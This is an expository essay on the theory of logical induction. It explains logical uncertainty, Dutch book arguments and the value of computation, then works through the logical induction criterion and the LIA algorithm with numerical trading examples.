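# Logical induction and the value of thinking longer

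## Why thinking alone can change a reasoner's probabilities

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them by computing for longer. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, introduced it in 2016. It is a theory of belief and does not settle whether an agent with such beliefs would choose to think for longer before acting, and people who have worked on it disagree about this. Both the theory and the dispute arise because ordinary probability theory does not describe a reasoner who has all the relevant facts but has not yet worked out what follows from them.

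### Two ways of not knowing

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer may know exactly which program the computer runs and still be unable to predict its output. The output might depend on a coin toss that she did not see, in which case she has to look at the coin because thinking will not help. Or the program might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, in which case she needs only time to do the calculation herself, not a new observation.

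Her uncertainty about the coin is empirical, while her uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which concerns what follows from things she already knows and can be reduced by thinking alone. Most practical problems involve both kinds. An engineer may be unsure both how much traffic a bridge will carry and what her equations imply about a load she has already measured.

People can be more or less confident in a logical claim, and some levels of confidence seem more reasonable than others. Yuan (2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Nobody has the computing power to find this digit, and most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed and mathematicians have never proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π.

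Yuan also mentions large numbers that may or may not be prime. Before any test, the chance that a large number N is prime is roughly 1 in ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number of a hundred digits, that is about 1 in 230. If a reasoner notices that the number is odd, she can rule out the half of all numbers that are even, and the chance rises to about 1 in 115. If she then adds up the digits and finds that the total is not a multiple of 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 77. If the total is a multiple of 3, the chance drops to zero. She has the full number from the start, so only her arithmetic changes the probability.

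### Why the laws of probability forbid this

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a formal language, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is even". Axioms are the sentences that a reasoner accepts without proof. The usual axioms for whole numbers are those of Peano arithmetic, which cover zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof is a finite series of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a theorem is a sentence that has a proof. The steps of computing a digit of π can be written out as a proof, so one of the sentences "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" is already a theorem, even if nobody has computed the digit.

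A probability can be treated as a betting price. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 60% is willing to pay or accept 60 cents for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) used this idea to defend the laws of probability. If a person's prices break those laws, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, each acceptable at her own prices, that together lose her money whatever happens. This is called a Dutch book, and prices that don't allow one are called coherent.

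The most important of these laws here is that if A implies B, A cannot be more probable than B. Suppose someone breaks it by pricing A at 60 cents and B at 40 cents. The bookmaker sells her a share of A and buys a share of B from her, which leaves her 20 cents down. If both sentences are true, she collects $1 on A and owes $1 on B, so she is still 20 cents down, as she is if both are false. If B is true and A is false, she owes $1 on B and loses $1.20 in total. A cannot be true while B is false, because A implies B.

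Let A be "1+1=2" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose B is true. Then B is a theorem, and in standard logic every sentence implies a theorem, so A implies B. By the law just given, B must be at least as probable as A. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability exactly) must therefore be as sure of this digit as of 1+1=2. If B is false, its negation is a theorem, and B gets probability 0. The argument holds no matter how long or difficult the proof is.

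Philosophers call such a reasoner logically omniscient, meaning that she is certain of every logical consequence of her beliefs. Yuan explains that a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic may still be unsure of sentences that those axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the sentence that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. But this makes the position odder, because she may not have ordinary mathematical doubts that a calculation would settle, only doubts that no amount of computing from her axioms could remove.

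The argument has a weak spot. A bookmaker can reliably exploit someone who prices "the digit is even" at 50 cents only if he knows whether to buy or sell, which requires finding the digit. Her loss is logically certain, but neither of them can see that until one of them does the computation. It seems harsh to call her irrational for failing to foresee a loss that the bookmaker could not foresee either. Garrabrant and colleagues build their theory on this point by weakening the Dutch book test so that it counts only betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

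### Why an ideal agent would never pay to compute

Logical omniscience has a consequence for how agents choose. Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to measure how good an outcome is for an agent. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose someone offers $10 for correctly saying whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and nothing for a wrong answer. Computing the digit first would cost $1 in time and electricity. For simplicity, let utility equal money. A person who thinks the two answers equally likely expects $5 if she guesses at once. If she computes the digit first, she is sure to win the $10 and nets $9 after the $1 cost. She should be willing to pay up to $5 for the computation.

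The textbook ideal agent, given the same offer, has coherent probabilities. If the digit is even, it already assigns "even" a probability of 1, so it expects $10 from answering at once. Computing the digit first would earn it the same $10 minus the $1 fee. It therefore won't pay anything for the computation, and is indifferent to it if it is free.

The result is general. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, treats a computation as a kind of experiment that the agent performs on itself, and the value of a computation can then be written in the way statisticians write the value of an experiment:

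V = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)] − c

Here r ranges over the computation's possible results, P(r) is the agent's present probability of each, U(a) is the utility of an act a, E stands for an expected value, and c is the utility lost by computing. The first term is the utility the agent expects if it learns the result and then picks the best act. The second is the utility it expects from picking the best act now. For a logically omniscient agent, one result has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. Learning a result that is already certain changes no expectation, so the first two terms are equal, V = −c, and the agent gains nothing by computing.

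The same theory creates the opposite problem for real people. If the cost of the computation rises to $50, any sensible person will guess, since she cannot win more than $10. But her fifty-fifty prices are incoherent, and unless she is lucky, she can only make them coherent by finding the digit. So a person who wants to live up to the ideal has to pay for the computation even when it costs more than the prize, although the ideal agent never pays for one. Both results arise because the theory doesn't describe an agent that does not yet have the answer.

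### Savage's request and Hacking's reply

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this difficulty back at least to Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). Good remarked that a person could in theory build up beliefs by reasoning alone, but that in practice this would take too long. The book also has a short section on degrees of belief about mathematical theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good with an early proposal for relaxing coherence to suit reasoners with limits.

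Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave expected utility theory its classic form, wrote in a passage Icard quotes that it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that the person has to decide on. But he suspected that any formal attempt to do this would end in "fruitless and endless regression". Presumably, he was worried that deciding whether a calculation is worth the effort takes another calculation, which may or may not be worth the effort itself.

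Thirteen years later, in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), Savage illustrated the problem with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory by accounting for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

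Icard separates two problems in Savage's question. The first is how to describe the beliefs of a person who knows what π is but does not know the digit. The second is how such a person should decide when thinking is worth the trouble. Solving the first does not necessarily solve the second.

Hacking, replying in the same issue of the journal, proposed to require coherence only with the implications that a person has already recognised. A case is possible for her if she has not yet ruled it out by observation or reasoning, and a Dutch book shows that she is irrational only if she loses money in every possible case. Fifty-fifty prices on the parity of the digit are therefore acceptable until she does the computation, which rules out one of the two cases and requires her price to move to 0 or 1. A person who never bothers to reason can still be criticised, because, as I. J. Good proved that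 same year, free information never lowers the expected value of a later choice.

Hacking was not much worried by the regress. His example is a programmer who can either solve a problem exactly or estimate the answer by the Monte Carlo method, which averages the results of many random trials. Choosing between the two may take ten minutes with a pencil, while the computation takes hours of machine time. Hacking argued that the programmer can ignore the ten minutes because practical estimates of cost are good only to one or two per cent. Ten minutes is about 1.7% of a ten-hour computation, which is within that margin.

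Icard accepts this, but only within limits. The programmer can ignore the time and effort of choosing a method because there is only one round of thinking about thinking, and it happens to be quick and easy. That isn't guaranteed in general. If the offer on the digit expired after ten minutes, a bettor who spent those ten minutes deciding whether to compute would miss the chance to bet. Hacking gave good practical advice, but not the theory that Savage had asked for.

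The philosopher Daniel Garber showed how to drop logical omniscience while keeping coherence, and applied this to a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein found that his new equations accounted for the drift, he had good reason to become more confident in them. Yet the drift was already certain, and updating on something already certain doesn't change any probabilities. On Garber's account, the equations became more probable because Einstein discovered a logical fact, that they imply the drift. Some of what looks like learning from evidence, even in physics, is therefore learning what one's own theory implies.

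### What a better theory has to supply

A reasoner needs much more than permission to be uncertain. Hacking's rule allows a person who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π to give 10% to each of the ten possibilities, but it also allows her to give 91% to the digit 7 and 1% to each of the others, because those probabilities also add up to 100% and she has recognised no implication that they violate. Almost everyone would think the second assignment was bad reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the whole family of proposals that relax coherence until a proof arrives leaves open which probabilities to assign in the meantime, when a reasoner suspects a connection but has not proved it.

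A better theory would therefore have to guide the prices before proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues collect the conditions that earlier writers had proposed. If a reasoner knows nothing specific about a sentence, the price should match how often similar sentences are true, which favours the person who says 10%. Of the sentences priced at 30 cents, about three in ten should be true. A reasoner should set a price at exactly 0 or 1 only once it has a proof, since updating by Bayes' theorem can never move a price away from those values. Finally, a computer must be able to carry out the procedure, but at least one earlier proposal cannot be computed even approximately.

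A good reasoner's prices should become coherent early, not just eventually. For example, if a program outputs a single number, the sentences "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" exclude each other. A good reasoner would notice this long before the program finished, and would keep the two prices to a total of no more than $1 while it was still running. A reasoner that priced both sentences at $1 for years, and corrected itself only when the program finished, would still end up coherent.

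These conditions all concern belief, the first of the two problems that Icard found in Savage's question. Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim to have dealt with the separate problem of the resources that thinking uses. They say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not "think about what to think about".

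## The test that defines a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues apply their weaker version of the Dutch book test to a reasoner who sets a price for every sentence every day, forever, and must buy or sell shares at those prices. She fails if some reasonably fast computer program could make unlimited money from her while risking only a limited amount. Making this precise takes several definitions, because on most days nobody knows yet whether the sentences she prices are true.

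### Proved sentences and the cases they leave open

The reasoner has access to a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases proved sentences over time and never withdraws them. Dₙ is the finite list of sentences released by day n, where a day is a numbered stage of computation with no fixed length. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic provable in at most n characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long appears on day one million.

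Traders also need a way to value a share before anyone has proved or refuted its sentence. The theory uses truth assignments for this, which mark every sentence in the language as true or false. A truth assignment is plausible on day n if it marks everything in Dₙ as true and treats "not", "and" and "or" correctly. For example, it must mark "A and B" as true exactly when it marks both A and B as true.

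Let A be "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd". At the start, all four combinations of true and false are plausible, including the one in which the digit is both even and odd. Three combinations remain after the process releases "A or B", and two remain after it releases "not both A and B". When it releases whichever of A and B is true, only one remains.

This is a very weak notion of possibility. Even "1+1=2" may count as false until the process has released it or something that settles it. The notion is useful because a computer can check the rules for "not", "and" and "or" over a finite list of sentences by going through the true-false combinations, whereas no computer can decide in general whether a set of claims is consistent with Peano arithmetic.

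### Prices and trades

On day n, the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. A market is the sequence of these prices, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a single computer program must be able to produce it. The prices on any one day don't have to obey the laws of probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner has to write down her prices because the theory separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones if the sum is long enough.

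A trading strategy for day n is a rule that takes all prices through that day and returns how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. A trader can sell shares it doesn't own, but it then owes $1 for each share whose sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues' example of one day's trades includes Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

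| Sentence | Price | Trade | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | −$3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | +$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in total. Its four shares of "1+1=2" are worth $4, and it owes nothing on "1+1≠2". It makes $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents if the conjecture is true, because it then owes $1.

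In symbols, a strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ))

where each ξ (xi) is a number of shares, which may depend on the prices and is negative for a sale. Each bracket stands for gaining one share and paying the day's price for it. A trader is an infinite sequence of strategies, T₁, T₂ and so on, one for each day.

A trader can make money without using the meaning of a sentence. In another of the paper's examples, the strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. It trades a number of shares of each equal to the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 5 cents and sells a tenth for 6 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible truth assignment, so the trader always keeps the extra cent.

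### When a trader exploits the prices

Given a truth assignment W, a trader's net worth is its cash, plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence that W makes true, minus $1 for every such share it owes. A trader T exploits a market P, relative to a deductive process D, if the set of numbers

{ W(T₁(P) + … + Tₙ(P)) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here Tᵢ(P) is the trade that the strategy for day i makes at the market's actual prices, so the sum is everything the trader has accumulated by day n. PC(Dₙ) is the set of truth assignments that are plausible on day n. The whole expression therefore collects every plausible value of the trader's net worth, on every day.

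The lower bound means that the trader is never down by more than some fixed sum, say $100, on any day in any plausible truth assignment. This excludes traders that raise their stakes without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It profits on every round, but the amount it could lose before each sale grows without limit, so it does not exploit the market. Without this condition, a gambler who doubled his stake after every loss could discredit sensible prices, because he would come out ahead at his first win, even though there would be no limit to what he might lose before it.

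A trader's profit has no upper bound if, for any sum, there is some day and some plausible truth assignment in which the trader is up by more than that sum. The profit only has to be possible. Suppose a trader spends at most $1 in total on shares in a sentence that the axioms never refute, and the number of shares it holds grows without limit. On every day, some plausible truth assignment makes the sentence true and the shares valuable, so the trader exploits the market even if the sentence is never proved.

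A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor and prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

### A theorem that stays at 50 cents

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9, the trader has spent $4.50, and its nine shares are worthless in some plausible truth assignments. From day 10 onwards, every plausible truth assignment makes the sentence true. The trader's ten shares are then worth $10 and cost $5, so it is $5 ahead. It is $50 ahead on day 100 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

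If the reasoner instead raises the price to $1 on day 10, the trader makes $4.50 on the nine shares it already has and nothing on any share it buys later, so its profit is limited. A reasoner therefore doesn't fail the test just by pricing one theorem badly until its proof appears.

But she can't treat every theorem this way. Suppose she prices each one at 50 cents until the process releases it. A trader could then work through an easily generated list, such as "1+1=2", "2+2=4" and "3+3=6", buying one share of a sentence, waiting for the process to release it, and then buying one share of a later sentence. It would make 50 cents each time and never have more than 50 cents at risk. To stop it, she has to raise her prices for sentences of this kind before their proofs arrive.

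### Two sentences that nobody ever proves

In the paper's other main example, neither of two sentences φ and ψ (psi) has a proof, but "φ or ψ" does. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5.

| Truth assignment | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | $20 | +$15 |
| Only φ true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only ψ true | $10 | +$5 |
| Neither true | $0 | −$5 |

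Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the last row is no longer plausible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in all the others. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain at least $5 each time, so it exploits the market. The prices are wrong because they add up to 50 cents, even though at least one of the two shares must be worth $1.

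The process never releases φ or ψ, so a bookmaker who paid out only on proved sentences would never pay this trader anything. Garrabrant and colleagues count the profit anyway because it is the same under every remaining truth assignment. Otherwise, a reasoner could set any prices she liked for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. One such pair is "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and its negation. Every plausible truth assignment makes exactly one of the two true from the first day, so a trader who bought both for a total of 50 cents could profit without waiting for the process to release anything.

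### Why trades must be continuous

Traders may only use strategies that are continuous in the prices, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the trade only slightly. This restriction is needed because sentences of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that produces the market's prices. For any day n, there is a sentence χ (chi) that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

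If the market prices χ at 49 cents, χ is true and a buyer gains 51 cents. If the price is exactly 50 cents, χ is false and a seller gains 50 cents. So a trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one share at any other price would always gain at least 50 cents. There is a new sentence of this kind for every day. If the rules allowed this trader, it could bet on a new one each time the deductive process settled the last, and it would exploit every possible market, so no reasoner could pass the test.

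The trader's strategy is discontinuous because it jumps from buying a whole share to selling a whole share at 50 cents. A continuous version might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and change the amount steadily in between, buying half a share at 49.5 cents and trading nothing at 50. If the market prices χ at 50 cents, χ is false, but the trader has sold no shares and so makes no money.

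The same reasoning applies to any continuous strategy for a single sentence. If the trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. A version of this fact for many sentences at once is central to the proof that logical inductors exist.

Continuity restricts traders less than it may seem to. Garrabrant and colleagues replace a sharp condition such as "x is greater than y" with a function that equals 0 when x is at most y, rises in a straight line as (x − y)/δ, and stays at 1 once x exceeds y by δ or more. A trader can multiply its order by this function, with any positive δ, however small. With δ at a thousandth of a cent, the result is very close to an all-or-nothing rule. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as letting traders see prices with only finite precision, so that an arbitrarily small difference can't reverse a trade.

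### Why traders have limited computing time

A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 100. If the limit is n², the program can take up to 10,000 steps on day 100 and a million on day 1,000.

The sentence χ also shows why traders' computing time has to be limited. The market's prices are computable, so a trader with unlimited time could run the market's own program and find the price of χ before writing its strategy. If the price was below 50 cents, the trader's strategy for that day would be to buy one share. Otherwise, it would be to sell one. Either strategy is continuous because it is a fixed order that doesn't depend on the price. But the trader would gain at least 50 cents every time, just like the discontinuous trader. Therefore, no computable market can withstand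 every computable trader. By the same argument, a logical inductor must take more than polynomial time to compute some of its prices, since otherwise an efficiently computable trader could work them out in advance.

The choice of polynomial time is mostly a matter of convenience. If one polynomial-time program runs on the output of another, for example, the two together still take polynomial time, which makes theorems easier to prove. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, their later and shorter account of the theory, that this choice is not crucial to the definition.

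With a stricter limit, such as n² steps, fewer traders take part and the test is easier to pass. A market that passes may take less computation, but it is also "dumber", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, because it may never correct a mistake that takes n³ steps to detect. A looser limit forces the market to respond to more patterns, and computing the prices takes longer.

Polynomial time is a generous limit by practical standards. A limit of n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, and on day 2 it permits about 10³⁰ steps, far more than any real computer could carry out.

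The test is also demanding because a trader's program may contain any finite amount of information, such as the exact day on which a certain theorem appears or the answers to a million hard questions. The market fails if any such program exploits it, even one that nobody knows how to write. Real traders would have to discover their strategies, so a market could survive all of them for a very long time and still not be a logical inductor.

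### Finite losses and bad prices

A logical inductor can lose any finite amount of money. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing its prices on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example sets every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of "1+1=2". A trader can buy only a limited number of shares that day, so its extra profit is limited and can't turn a bounded total profit into an unbounded one.

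So nobody can tell whether a market is a logical inductor from a finite record of its prices. A market could have any prices for its first million days, however foolish, and still pass the test if it used a logical inductor's prices from day 1,000,001 onward. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day, which matters for an agent that has to act on that day.

There is no general way to calculate how long the bad prices might last, either. A logical inductor's price for a provable sentence approaches $1, while its price for an unprovable one settles below $1. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin, such as one cent, and name a day after which the price would always be within that margin of $1. Anyone could then find out whether a given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking the price after the named day for smaller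 and smaller margins. They would eventually find either a proof or a price too low for a provable sentence. But logicians have shown that no program can determine provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can name the days. This holds for every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

### What changes from the classical Dutch book test

Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990) with pointing out that the classical bookmaker can exploit a reasoner who doesn't know a single logical fact. Someone who prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" at 50 cents therefore fails the classical test, but one such loss doesn't violate the logical induction criterion.

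A series of such losses may matter, depending on how hard the digits are to compute. Suppose that on every day n the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is even" at 50 cents. Programs can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so an efficiently computable trader can work out the winning side, bet on a new digit each time the process settles the last one, and exploit her. To pass, she has to get these digits right by the day she prices them, at least in the long run. Suppose instead that on day n she prices "the 10ⁿth digit of π is even", so that on day 12 she is pricing the trillionth digit. Nobody knows a way to compute these digits in time polynomial in n. If no such method exists and the digits have no other pattern that a fast program could use, she can keep pricing them at 50 cents and still pass.

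The plausible truth assignments play a similar role to the cases that Hacking's reasoner has not yet ruled out, but his rule also accepted the person who gave 91% to the digit 7. The logical induction criterion allows a probability of 91% for any finite number of digits. It does not allow it for every digit in the positions 10ⁿ, provided that about a tenth of them are 7s and they otherwise look random to every fast program. A trader can sell a share of "this digit is a 7" for 91 cents, wait for the process to settle it, and then sell another. The trader owes $1 about one time in ten, so it gains an average of 81 cents per sale, even though it can't compute any of the digits in advance.

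## The algorithm that computes the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm, LIA, that produces one for any deductive process. Each day, LIA combines the orders of a growing list of traders and sets prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing.

Unlike a real bookmaker, LIA has each trader's strategy before it sets the day's prices, so it can compute what the trader would order at any price.

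The algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm merges all efficiently computable traders into the single trader that MarketMaker faces.

### Prices that one trader cannot beat

When there is only one sentence, a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between, because its strategy is continuous. MarketMaker can choose that price. If the trader would buy at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, and nobody can profit by buying at that price because a share is worth at most $1. If the trader would sell at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $0.

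It is harder to set prices for many sentences, because the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts all the prices at once:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the old prices))

The rule raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, lowers the price of whatever it would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as the paper notes, but only the prices that the rule leaves unchanged matter. If a sentence's price doesn't change, the trader is either ordering no shares of it, buying at $1, or selling at $0. The trader can't make money in any of these cases, whichever sentences are true.

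Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. If a continuous rule sends every point in a solid cube to a point in the same cube, the rule leaves at least one point where it is. This holds in any finite number of dimensions. The possible prices of k sentences form a cube with k dimensions, and the rule is continuous because the trader's strategy is.

The theorem doesn't show how to find these prices, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to them. If a trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, the rule changes prices of 50 and 60 cents to 60 and 50, then back to 50 and 60, forever. Prices of 55 cents each would stay the same.

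MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force. It tries one finite list of fractional prices after another until it finds one that satisfies

W(Tₙ(P)) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every truth assignment W

where Tₙ(P) is the trader's order for day n at those prices. In words, the day's order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. MarketMaker only has to check the sentences that the trader trades, so ten sentences require at most 1,024 combinations of true and false. It allows a small gain because the exact solution may not consist of fractions. The search always ends, since there are fractions as close as necessary to the exact solution and a small enough change in the prices changes the trader's gain only slightly.

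The trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and 12.5 cents on day 3. Its total gain by day n is at most 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which is less than $1, so it can't exploit the market, although it may lose any amount.

### Why each trader needs a budget

The criterion concerns infinitely many traders, and MarketMaker can't stop all of them from exploiting the prices if TradingFirm only adds up their orders. Suppose one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $1 a day. Their combined gain is zero, so MarketMaker would accept the prices even though the first trader is exploiting them.

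Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a fixed budget of b dollars. Each day, it multiplies the trader's order by the smallest value of

1 / max(1, L/M)

over all truth assignments that are plausible that day. L is the amount the order would lose in a given truth assignment, and M is the money the trader would have left there, which is b plus its earlier gains or minus its earlier losses. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget is down $3 in some plausible truth assignment, so that it has $2 left. If today's order could lose $8 there, Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter. If the order could lose no more than the remaining money in any plausible truth assignment, it goes through in full.

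Budgeter also tracks what the trader's original orders would have lost. If that loss reaches b dollars in any plausible truth assignment, Budgeter blocks all the trader's orders from the next day on. A trader can therefore make at most one reduced trade before its orders are blocked.

Of the three parts, only Budgeter uses the deductive process directly. MarketMaker guards against all truth assignments, including those the process has ruled out. Once the process has released a theorem, a trader that buys it can't lose in any plausible truth assignment, so Budgeter doesn't restrict the purchase. A trader that keeps selling the theorem for less than it is worth loses money in every plausible truth assignment and eventually drops out.

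A trader that exploits the market can still do so under a budget, provided the budget is large enough. By definition, such a trader's losses have a limit, and if its budget is above that limit, all its orders go through unchanged. The limit is different for each trader, so TradingFirm includes every trader many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.

### One trader in place of all the others

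To merge the traders, TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficiently computable ones. No program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm pairs every program with every polynomial and enforces the limit itself. If the polynomial is n² + 5, TradingFirm stops the program after n² + 5 steps on day n. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trade that day. Every pair gives an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears on the list.

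Trader number k joins on day k, and TradingFirm multiplies the orders of its version with budget b by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. Trader 1 with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/4, and trader 3 with a $4 budget has a weight of 1/128. The combined order for day n is

Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ · Budgeter(b, trader k)

Only n traders have joined by day n, but each has infinitely many budgets. TradingFirm can still calculate the sum. All budgets larger than the most a trader could have lost so far have the same effect on that trader, so TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step.

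The weights also limit the combined trader's losses. A version with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the combined trader loses at most the sum of b · 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ over all k and b, which is $2.

LIA runs these parts in a loop. On day n, TradingFirm uses the prices of earlier days to write the combined order as a formula in that day's prices. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and LIA records them.

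Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices. It would be number k on the list, and with some budget b, its gains would have no upper limit. The combined trader would receive 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its gains would also have no upper limit. But MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's gains below $1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA.

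The same argument shows how weak the protection can be. If the combined trader is always less than $1 ahead and loses at most $2 on the other traders, trader k with budget b is always less than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars ahead. This limit is $12 for trader 1 with a $1 budget and about $3.2 billion for trader 10 with a $20 budget. Both limits are finite, which is all the criterion requires, but the order of the traders on the list clearly matters.

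### A market with two traders

To see how traders' disagreements turn into a price, suppose the market has one sentence, φ, and two traders with equal weights. At a price of p dollars, trader A orders 0.7 − p shares and trader B orders 3(0.4 − p) shares, where a negative order is a sale. A buys at any price below 70 cents and B sells at any price above 40 cents. When the price changes, B's order changes three times as much as A's.

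MarketMaker can set the price at which the two orders cancel:

(0.7 − p) + 3(0.4 − p) = 1.9 − 4p = 0, so p = 0.475

At 47.5 cents, A buys 0.225 shares and B sells 0.225 shares. The price is a weighted average of A's 70 cents and B's 40 cents, with B's figure counting three times as much. If φ is true, A gains about 11.8 cents and B loses the same amount. If φ is false, A loses about 10.7 cents and B gains that amount.

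Suppose each trader has a budget of 15 cents (LIA uses whole dollars, but small amounts suit this example). Neither can lose that much on day 1, so Budgeter doesn't change their orders. On day 2, the deductive process settles φ, and both traders place the same kind of order for a new sentence that is still open.

If φ was true, B has about 3.2 cents left and A has about 26.8 cents. B's order is to sell far more shares than it can afford to, so Budgeter cuts the order to about an eighth, and the two traders' orders cancel at 61.7 cents instead of 47.5. B's original order would have taken it over its budget, so B drops out on day 3. If there is another new sentence that day, A alone sets the sentence's price.

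| Day | Price if φ was true | Price if φ was false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 cents | 47.5 cents |
| 2 | 61.7 cents | 43.3 cents |
| 3 | 70 cents | 40 cents |

In LIA itself, B would keep some influence, because its versions with larger budgets would continue trading. The versions with budgets above m dollars have 2⁻ᵐ of a trader's original total weight, so the trader's influence halves with each further whole dollar that it could plausibly have lost. A trader that has at some point been down $10 has about a thousandth of its original weight left.

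TradingFirm never increases the weight of a successful trader. Gains let the trader place larger orders without exceeding its budget, but it does so only if its own program specifies them. Otherwise, the trader's influence grows only because the traders that bet against it drop out.

### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for LIA, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. But the brute-force search is impractical. If MarketMaker had to price 30 sentences and tried only whole numbers of cents, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible lists of prices, and it might have to check each one against about a billion truth assignments. Whole cents would probably not be precise enough either, because by day 30 MarketMaker can allow a gain of only about a billionth of a dollar. It would also be pricing whichever sentences the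 traders happened to trade, rather than the ones an agent needed to know about.

A later implementation in Python avoids part of the problem by having the user supply the traders, since running through all possible programs would make even a small test impractical. In its worked example, a single trader buys a sentence at prices below 80 cents, and the search settles on a price of 80 cents. The implementation helps show how the parts fit together, but it protects the prices only against the strategies that the user supplied.

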